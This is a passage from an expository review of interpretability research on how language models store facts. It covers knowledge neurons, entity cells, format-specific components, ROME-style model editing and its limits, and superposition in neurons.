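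Two facts of the same type, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different types. Some of the neurons may therefore be tied to the relation "capital of" rather than to Ireland.

Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, partly because the researchers examined only the position at which the model produces the answer. They could therefore find neurons that help produce "Dublin" but not neurons that detect "Ireland" at its own position. A similar search on the apple prompt in GPT-2 Large would probably pick out neuron 892, though nobody would say it stores a fact about apples.

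### Knowledge or patterns of expression?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on phrases where grammar decides the answer, such as "those horses" rather than "that horses". In BERT, it led to two neurons. One, in layer 9 (counting from 0), was among the selected neurons for every noun paired with "these" or "those". The other, in layer 10, was selected for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". The search found the grammar neurons in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts and narrowed them down about as precisely.

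Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely after the model had seen a plural noun. The search that found the neuron had not used these words, so the neuron's role is broader than the search showed. But "scattered" also became less likely, and although it is more common with plural nouns, English allows it with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. They also found that suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices.

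On this basis they argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge of language or the world. The experiment does show that the search is not specific to facts, because it finds neurons that support an answer, whatever makes the answer right. But the neurons it finds for capitals may still contain factual information, since a search can pick up more than one kind of thing.

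The small number of overturned choices is stronger evidence. The model still makes the right choice in about 95% of cases without the neuron, so other parts of the model must also support that choice. The same reasoning applies to facts, where the probability of the answer fell by less than a third.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as "knowledge". Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows dentists treat toothaches to also know that they treat tooth pain. A neuron that promotes one word near the output could not meet this standard by itself, even if it regularly contributed to a system that did.

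### Neurons that depend on the question

The original knowledge-neuron method requires one-word answers. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) got around this in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* by making the questions multiple-choice, so that the model only had to produce a letter. They tested Llama-2-7B on 552 questions from six school subjects. When they selected neurons with an adapted version of the knowledge-neuron method, changing those neurons affected unrelated questions as much as the question used to select them.

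One reason is that some high-scoring neurons promote option letters such as "A" or common words such as "the". Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each neuron's score by a weight:

weight = log [number of questions / (number of questions for which the neuron scores highly + 1)]

Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to words that appear in most documents. With 552 questions, a neuron that scores highly for just one of them gets about eight times the weight of one that scores highly for 275. The researchers also removed the most common neurons. Amplifying the remaining neurons, about 13 per question, affected their own question 4.4 times as much as unrelated ones, and suppressing them affected it 5.6 times as much.

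These ratios show that more selective sets of neurons exist, but not how large the effects were. A ratio of 5.6 could come from changes of 56% and 10%, or of 5.6% and 1%. It is also unclear whether the same neurons would matter if the model had to write out the answer instead of choosing a letter.

Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact share the same knowledge neurons. Their procedure could not test this well, because it discarded any neuron that mattered for only a few wordings. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) examined the assumption directly and reports that facts which violate it are common. The paper instead proposes "query localization", in which neurons correspond to queries rather than to facts, and the model selects among them dynamically. A method for erasing facts based on this idea did 8% and 9% better than two alternatives in Llama-3-8B. This is modest support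 for the idea, since the method could have done better for other reasons.

If the neurons do depend on the query, the model may have no single set of neurons for the capital of Ireland, only neurons for particular ways of asking about it. But the model could still recognise "Ireland" in the same way for every question about the country.

### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons of this kind. They call them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that represents one person. Their prompts kept the entity constant and varied the attribute, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of a single fact. They measured every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

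Some neurons are highly active on all text, so the researchers first expressed each activation a as a distance from the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts, in standard deviations. They then computed a stability score:

z = (a − μ) / σ

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Both formulas also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The score S is high when a neuron is strongly and steadily active. If z is 9 on one prompt and 11 on another, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 1, and S is 100. If z is 5 and 15 instead, the mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is 5 and S is only 20. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

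The researchers applied this to 200 popular entities in seven models. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also everyday words. Their top neurons were in layers 22 and 27.

They then multiplied each candidate cell's activation by factors from 1 down to −3 and measured how well the model recalled facts about the entity. Recall was scored on a scale where 1.0 is normal and total loss is defined by how the model handles a name it has never seen. For Barack Obama's cell, a neuron in layer 2, recall fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump, the control, barely changed (0.996). Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required a substantial loss for the target entity and otherwise normal behaviour.

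To test whether activating one cell is enough to recall facts about an entity, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the position of X, they set the model's activity to its average over many entities and then activated one entity's cell. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions. With the real name in place, the model met this standard on 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities. On those 109 questions, activating the right cell succeeded 63.3% of the time. The success rate was 1.8% with the average activity alone and also with another entity's cell activated. Activating several cells at once hardly helped, raising the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42 out of 79.

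Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top cell as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top cell, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. This suggests that the cells respond to the entity rather than to a particular string of tokens. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, changed little. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test.

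### How much do the entity cells show?

Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 does much more than remove the neuron. If Obama's cell normally adds 10 units of its output vector to the residual stream, deleting the cell removes those 10 units. Multiplying its activation by −3 makes it subtract 30 units instead, a change four times as large as deletion. This could cancel information about Obama from other neurons, and recall would then fail even if the model could normally do without the cell. Nanda had made a similar objection when Miller and Neo reversed the sign of the " an" neuron. The experiment shows that the cell's output direction matters for recalling facts about Obama, but it is weaker evidence that the cell itself is necessary.

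The control has a related problem. The intervention multiplies the cell's existing activation, so it does almost nothing when the cell is inactive. If Obama's cell is inactive at "Trump", recall for Trump will stay normal almost automatically. This confirms that the cell is selective, but it does not test whether such a large change would damage other facts if applied at Trump's name.

The injections have a different weakness. The researchers set the cell's activation to

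m + α · (v − m)

where m is the cell's average activation over many entities and v is its activation for the target entity. With α = 1, the cell is as active as it would be if the name were there. The researchers tried nine values of α up to 200 for each entity and kept the best, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a fixed strength would. A success at α = 64 would show that the model can use the cell's output to find the answer, but not that the cell normally supplies enough of it.

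The 63.3% figure also covers only entities whose cells had passed the suppression test and questions that the model could already answer. By the paper's criterion for whole entities, 74 of the 131 cells passed the injection test on their own. That is 37% of the original 200 entities, all of which were popular. George Washington, Mark Twain, Italy and California had no cell that passed the suppression test, despite their fame.

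The stability score does not compare entities, so a neuron with a high score for one entity may also respond to others. The city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid had the same top neuron, as did Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. These neurons may respond to a shared word or to a group of related things. But "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" had different top neurons, so entities that share a word do not always share a neuron.

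Yona and colleagues also say that they used two prompts per entity to find the neurons, which can make individual results unstable. A standard deviation based on two values can be tiny by chance, and among roughly half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal activations on both prompts. The later tests of the neurons are therefore more important than the score.

Those tests gave weaker results in models other than Qwen2.5. The table shows how many of the 200 candidate cells passed the suppression test. It also shows the number of entities linked to those cells for which injecting up to five cells then restored knowledge.

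| Model | Passed suppression | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, gave intermediate results. Its top cells were also in the early layers, but 42 entities remained after the filters for suppression and correct answers, and the effects were noisier. In OLMo-7B, suppressing the target's cell also reduced recall for the control entity. In the four models from other families, the top cells were spread over more layers, including deeper ones, and the top cell stayed the same in only 30% to 50% of attempts when the form of a name changed.

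Yona and colleagues suggest that these differences could arise because other models represent entities with groups of neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss. They add that the mix of training data may also explain why the pattern is so clear in Qwen2.5. For now, the evidence for single-neuron entity cells is good for many popular entities in one model and its tuned version, but limited elsewhere.

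### One fact in several formats

Even finding a neuron reliably tied to France would not show where the model stores the fact that Paris is its capital. Elhelo and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same parameters for this fact in an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement. They first examined what happens during training.

If one store served every format, a model that has learned a fact in one format should soon show it in any other format it can handle. The researchers tested this on 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different stages of its training, with 230 facts and six formats. In symbols, the prediction is

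E(f, t) ≤ max [E(f, other), E(t)]

E(f, t) is the first version of the model that reliably retrieves fact f in format t. E(f, other) is the first version that retrieves it in any other format, and E(t) is the first version that retrieves at least a quarter of all facts in format t. If the model learns to answer an open question about the capital of France at step 100,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 120,000, it should choose "Paris" in a multiple-choice question by step 120,000.

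The researchers excluded cases that could not test the prediction, which left 1,031 fact-format pairs. The fact failed to appear on time in 47.9% of them. The rate was 50.3% in a model with 32 billion parameters.

Facts that the model first learned in formats where it produces the answer usually appeared in the other formats too, but facts it first learned in multiple-choice form appeared on time in only 3% to 42% of cases, except in true-or-false statements. Elhelo and colleagues note that recognising an answer may require less knowledge than producing it. This offers a simpler explanation for some of the failures. A single store could hold a fact strongly enough for the model to pick "Paris" out of four cities, but too weakly for it to produce the word unaided.

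To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers also tested whether the log-probability of a right answer is just the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. It was not, and in the final version, how a particular fact combined with a particular format explained 23% of the variation. A shared store might still produce part of this effect, because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so easy facts bunch together in easy formats.

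The masks described earlier are more direct evidence, because removing the components for one fact in one format hardly affected other facts and formats. Results for five types of fact in three models were similar to those for official languages in OLMo-2-7B. In Gemma-2-27B, which the researchers tested on two types of fact, accuracy on the target fact and format fell by 10% to 93%.

This is different from saying that the model holds several copies of a fact. If it had two interchangeable copies of "Paris", removing one would do no harm, because the other would still supply the answer in every format. The table compares the expected effects of removing one part of the mechanism for the capital of France under four simple arrangements.

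| What the model has, and what is removed | France, open question | France, other formats | Other countries, open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable copies; one copy | works | works | works |
| One shared store; the entry for France | fails | fails | works |
| A shared store with a reader for each format; the open-question reader | fails | works | fails |
| Separate parts for each fact and format; the part for France in open questions | fails | works | works |

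Only the last row matches the experiment, but a real network could combine these arrangements, and the search would not detect all of them equally well. It penalises any component whose removal harms the same fact in another format, so it would normally leave a component that holds "Paris" for every format out of every mask. The results therefore show that format-specific parts exist, but they do not rule out a shared part. The accuracy that often remained after the removal is consistent with a network that has a shared part and with one that does not.

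When Elhelo and colleagues allowed the masks to overlap, on average only 5% of the neurons selected for either of two formats were selected for both, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. They still penalized side effects, so this low figure does not rule out a larger shared part either.

The separation was less complete when the model reasoned in writing before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the components for a fact about a landmark reduced accuracy in the matching format by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most harmful components from a different format reduced accuracy by up to 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with reasoning. The researchers conclude that written reasoning draws on components for several formats. For example, a model that first writes out where a landmark is has turned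 a multiple-choice question into a sentence to complete.

### Access without storage

The results on entity cells suggest that many facts depend on one neuron, while those on masks suggest that a single fact depends on different components in different formats. The two findings are compatible if an entity cell provides access to facts about an entity without storing them. Obama's cell would then respond to his name and write a vector that identifies him. Later components would use this vector to retrieve his spouse or birthplace, and some of them might work only in certain formats. Yona and colleagues favour this reading and describe the cells as access points to distributed factual circuits.

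The injection results do not prove it. A neuron adds the same output vector whatever the question, but a vector with thousands of entries could point partly towards "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic" at once. In that case the neuron would store some of the facts, and later layers would only have to select the right one.

The cells' position in the first few layers makes this less likely, though the best evidence comes from another model. In Meng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL, a clean vector from the lowest layers helped only if the MLP layers above could process it. An early vector in that model evidently identified the subject but did not contain most of the model's information about it. If Qwen2.5 works similarly, Obama's cell provides what later layers need to retrieve his wife's name, but the name itself is stored mostly in those layers' weights.

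Applying both methods to the same model could test this account. If it is right, suppressing an entity cell should harm every fact about the entity in every format, while removing one of the masks should harm only one fact in one format. So far, the entity-cell results are clearest in Qwen2.5, while Elhelo and colleagues trained their masks on OLMo-2 and Gemma-2.

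## Does finding a fact show where to change it?

Experiments since 2022 have cast doubt on the inference that an engineer who knows which weights hold an outdated fact should change those weights. They have also cast doubt on the reverse inference, which researchers have made, that a successful change is evidence that the fact was in the weights they changed.

### A weight matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test their hypothesis that middle MLP layers store facts. ROME changes only W, the matrix of output weights in one MLP layer, and treats it as a memory that returns a value for each key. A key k is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, unlike in the key-value view of Geva and colleagues, where each neuron has its own key. The value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream at that token.

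Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. To find the key, ROME runs the model on the name with each of 50 short random texts placed before it, then averages the activations. To find the new value v, an optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the vector replaces the layer's output at the name. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the edit changes the building's location but not what kind of thing it is.

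The new matrix W′ must return v for k. Many matrices do, and ROME picks the one that changes the values of other keys least, in total squared error:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is the key covariance, KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which neurons tend to be active together. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, which is why the method is "rank-one". For any other key q, the formula implies

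W′q − Wq = s · (v − Wk), where s = (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every key therefore gets the same change, scaled by how much it resembles k.

In a two-dimensional example, let C and W both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still maps (0, 1) to itself. But the key (0.6, 0.8) now yields (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8), because its s is 0.6 and its output therefore changes by 60% of Λ. If this were the key for another landmark in Seattle, the edit would also shift the layer's output for that landmark part of the way toward Paris.

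The covariance can shift this spill-over but not remove it. Suppose the two entries are often active together in the Wikipedia sample, so that C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The s of (0.6, 0.8) falls to 0.2, but that of (0, 1) goes from 0 to −0.5, and this key now yields (0.5, 0.5). The formula reduces the effect on the more typical key but increases it on the less typical one. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to keep keys apart, but subjects that activate similar neurons will still share some of the change.

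### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns a lower probability than the truth. Across 7,500 edits in GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one for practically all of the original prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that share the old answer, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact lowered this to 40.4%. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician". It wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy both before and after the edit.

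The best layer for editing also seemed to agree with causal tracing. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the peak that tracing had found for MLP outputs. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. They also reported an important limitation: the edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the model's answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark, which requires a second edit.

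### Tracing does not predict where edits succeed

The agreement between the two peaks is an agreement between averages. If tracing really shows where to edit, a fact that it places in layer 17 should be easier to edit there than a fact that it places in layer 5. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine of the 28 layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

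rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.951 scores 0.931/0.98 = 0.95.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. An engineer would therefore do better to always edit the same early-to-middle layer than to choose a layer based on the tracing result for each fact.

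ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer. The 94.7% therefore doesn't show that editing requires a precise choice of layer. Because nearly all the other edits succeeded, there was also little variation left for tracing to predict. But this ceiling effect can't fully explain why tracing predicted so little, because Hase and colleagues found much the same with paraphrases, similar subjects, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other editing methods.

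They also tried editing problems that should be closer to causal tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already knows. In the closest match, they obscured the subject with noise, as in causal tracing, and edited the model to give the true answer despite the noise. Across all problems and methods, the choice of layer to edit explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in how well the edit worked. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

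### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, which can differ from where an edit can change the answer. On this view, the mismatch doesn't refute the tracing results, but a successful edit at the same layer doesn't confirm them on its own.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20 of GPT-J, outside the range that ROME and similar methods usually edit, yet those methods could still change the facts. Hase and colleagues find this puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Part of the answer may be that ROME optimises the value it inserts, v, separately for the chosen layer, so that the rest of the network outputs "Paris". The layer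 may never produce a similar vector in normal use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found such an unused route in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. Patching all of the layer 8 MLP's activity slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary", but patching a single optimised direction within that activity reduced the preference by 46.7%. The direction combined a part that differs between prompts but can't affect the output with a part that can affect the output but normally hardly varies. The patch pushed the second part to unusual values, which opened a route the model does not ordinarily use. The paper proposes that rank-one edits can succeed in a similar way, which would explain why they work in layers where tracing finds little.

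Based on their search for minimal paths, Hochman and colleagues suggest instead that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary step in processing the subject's vector, which need not be where the knowledge is stored. This is plausible for edits in early layers. But their experiments patch activations and do not edit weights, and the proposal fits less well with ROME's success in late layers. Llama usually finished processing the name in early layers, whereas ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J. The models differ, so these results do not directly contradict each other, but an edit that late seems more likely to override a finished result than to change a step leading to it.

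### Editing the lookup instead of the output

These comparisons mostly test whether the model gives the new answer to a prompt much like the one used for the edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the change also survives a new question format or an attempt to reverse it. It covers both editing and unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model without necessarily replacing it.

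Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing which components to edit. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, picks those whose activity most affects the final answer. The other method picks the MLP layers that add facts to the subject's vector, a step called the lookup stage. To find these layers for athletes and their sports, they trained probes on every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then chose the MLP layers that contribute most through those components. They expected output tracing to favour the shared components that extract and format an answer. Changing those could stop the model from giving a fact in answer to one kind of question while leaving the fact in the residual stream for other kinds.

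The researchers fine-tuned only the chosen components and kept the number of trainable parameters the same for the main methods. The models were Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In one task, they used sentence-completion prompts to reassign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the same athletes. Models edited at the lookup stage chose the new sport more often than the others, by more than 40 percentage points.

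To check whether the edits had removed the old facts, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. If the facts were gone, training on the first half should help little with the second. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup stage. Probes also recovered the athletes' original sports with almost 100% accuracy from the early layers of models edited by output tracing, even though those models now named different sports.

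These results complicate the claim that location is useless for editing, but they are consistent with what Hase and colleagues found about causal tracing. Edits guided by output tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse. The advantage of editing the lookup stage also depended on the task. When the edits changed every athlete in one sport to a golfer, most methods performed about equally well, though lookup edits did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. On CounterFact, lookup edits again did best on paraphrases and multiple-choice questions, but the retraining test did not distinguish the methods because none of the models relearned the facts.

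### How far an edit reaches

Editing one fact in a model often fails to change other facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still place it in France. RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, tests whether an edit spreads to related facts. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change the weights, such as ROME, averaged below 50% in the benchmark's original study. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

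More recent editors improve on this unevenly. *SUIT* (2025) uses 100 edits about well-known subjects to compare MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, with two newer methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates most of the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
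|---|---|---|---|
| Prince's full name leads to the new sibling | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |
| The profession of Prince's sibling changes to match | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Facts that follow logically from the edit change too | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| "The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records" changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other facts about Prince, such as his mother, stay the same | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

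The two newer methods handle other names for the subject perfectly, but miss about three quarters or more of the logical consequences. They also give wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions about other facts that should have stayed the same, so an edit can fail to change some facts it should while also changing facts it shouldn't. The scores of zero are less certain, because three different methods all scored exactly zero, which may be partly due to the test questions.

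*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that directly concerns location. It tests ROME on GPT-J with questions that combine two facts, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" An edit can change the first fact, making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building so that the answer becomes France, or the second, moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The table shows accuracy on rephrased questions about the edited fact alone and on the two-step questions.

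| Layers edited | First step, alone | First step, combined | Second step, alone | Second step, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

An edit to the second step at layer 5 works for most direct questions but almost never when the two steps are combined. This is probably because the model must first work out that the tallest building is the Burj Khalifa, and by then it has passed layer 5 and can no longer use the new location. Layer 20 comes late enough, and the combined score rises even though the edit generalises much worse there. In late layers, the subject's key seems to depend more on the wording of the question, so a rephrased question may not match the key that ROME stored.

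He and colleagues therefore inserted the same fact at six depths. This raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, with all of the gain in the second step. But on a separate test of 100 CounterFact edits, the proportion of similar subjects that kept their true answers fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive. Some of the remaining failures may have little to do with editing, because the prompts discouraged the model from writing out the intermediate step, which makes two-step questions harder in general. Still, the experiment shows that the best layer for a fact depends on how the model will use it. The alternative paths of Hochman and colleagues suggest that a model can retrieve facts learned in ordinary training at more than one depth. If so, those facts may be less exposed to this problem.

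Another approach is to edit related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B on 200 questions that each combine two to four facts. Its method scored a relative 9.4% higher than the strongest alternative on average, and 15.8% higher on four-fact questions. However, every method received the other changed facts for each question as input. The score also counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would say something else. The results therefore do not show that editing one fact alone also updates the facts that follow from it.

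The same difficulty arises when the question format changes. Elhelo and colleagues found different components behind the same fact in different formats, and they warn that editing or unlearning a fact in one format may leave it intact in others. They did not test any edits, but the multiple-choice results of Guo and colleagues fit the warning, since most edits that worked for sentence completion barely carried over. An engineer who checks an edit only in its original format could easily conclude, wrongly, that the old fact is gone.

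### What a successful edit proves

We can conclude from a successful edit that a place holds a fact only if we know that similar edits elsewhere fail. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) made this comparison in Alpaca-7B for truthfulness, which is a general behaviour rather than a single fact. An earlier method used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then made answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each selected head's output. When Wang and Veitch applied the same method to randomly chosen heads, it often had no noticeable effect, which made the selected heads look special.

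They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimised for each set of heads. Both the selected heads and the random ones now performed about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, so the original difference had come from the quality of the edits. The method computed its vectors from the same activations that the probes had used to choose the heads, so it produced better vectors for heads where the probes did well. When they optimised edits to single heads, five of 24 chosen at random worked as well as the best larger edits, and none of those five had scored highly with the probes.

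Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour. Location still made some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not reach the same level. But their result means that claims about location should meet a demanding standard, with the best possible edit at the proposed place doing better than the best possible edit elsewhere.

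Guo and colleagues' experiments come closer to this standard than most. They compared the lookup layers with randomly chosen MLP layers, among other controls, and tested whether the edits held up under formats and retraining that the edits had not targeted. But they used much the same fine-tuning procedure at each location and did not search for the best edit there. Their results are good evidence that the lookup stage is a better place to change facts about athletes with that procedure, but weaker evidence that the facts are stored there, since a better edit elsewhere might have been just as robust.

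## Does a typical neuron have one job?

A label such as "the ' an' neuron" is useful only if it still fits when the neuron is active in other text. If neuron 892 of GPT-2 Large only promotes " an", researchers can test that one function by silencing the neuron, and they know what it does when it is active in a new prompt. But if it also helped with chemical formulas and Korean verbs, silencing it would disrupt all three, and a label based on one prompt could be wrong for the next. In a model full of such neurons, hardly any would pass a test of specificity, and researchers would need a different unit of analysis.

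Even if every neuron had only one job, storing a single fact could still take many neurons. When Dai and colleagues silenced the neurons they had selected for a fact, the probability of the right answer fell by less than a third. Knowing exactly what those neurons do would not make it easier to find where else the model stores the fact.

For several years, most researchers expected a typical neuron to have several unrelated jobs, partly because of what they saw in individual neurons and partly because of a hypothesis about how networks save space.

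### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a direction in the model's activity that represents one concept. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so at most two features can be completely independent. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles, which causes some interference between them.

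Suppose that five features share two dimensions, with directions 72 degrees apart around a circle, each of length 1. An active feature adds its vector to the activity. To read feature j, a later component takes the dot product of the activity with the direction of j:

reading(j) = sum, over all active features i, of cos(angle between i and j)

The cosine is 1 for a feature with itself, 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features 144 degrees apart. The component detects a feature if its reading is above 0.31, a threshold just high enough to exclude the reading caused by a single active neighbour.

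| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.500 | −1.618 | −0.500 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

When feature 1 is active alone, only feature 1 passes the threshold, so the component reads it correctly. Features 1 and 2 also pass when they are active together. But when features 1 and 3 are active, both fall below the threshold and feature 2, which is absent, passes instead. This happens because the vectors for features 1 and 3 add up to a shorter vector that points exactly along feature 2. A different threshold would not help, because the absent feature has a higher reading than either active one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a similar arrangement, in which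 "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple".

Five of the ten possible pairs go wrong in this way. These errors matter more when features often occur together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 0.1% of cases. If each is active 20% of the time, this rises to about 26%. Most concepts are rare in text, so a network could gain a lot of capacity while making few errors.

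### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. In the best-known example, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2020 that one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed to have the same problem. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

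Superposition would explain such neurons. If the two dimensions in the example are two neurons, the first has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and 0.309 for features 2 and 5, so it responds to three features. But *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Polysemanticity is an observation about what activates a neuron, and superposition is one possible cause of it.

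Polysemanticity and superposition can each occur without the other. For example, two features in two dimensions can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron has an activation of 0.71 for both features, so it looks polysemantic, but there is no superposition, and a later component can read each feature without interference.

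Conversely, each neuron can have one job while the neurons' outputs overlap. GPT-2 Large has 144 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so their outputs would have to overlap even if every neuron detected a single concept. Showing that each neuron has one job would therefore not rule out superposition in the residual stream or the difficulty it adds to locating facts.

### The evidence up to 2024

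Gurnee and colleagues limited each of their probes to a few neurons, sometimes just one. They found that combinations of polysemantic neurons represented many of the features in early layers. In middle layers, some broad features of the context seemed to have dedicated neurons. Because this method starts with a list of features, it can find neurons that match the list but can't show what the other neurons do.

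In 2023, OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts from the explanation alone. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored. Only about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%) had explanations that met the project's threshold. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls this figure in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) as the result of its "most generous measure".

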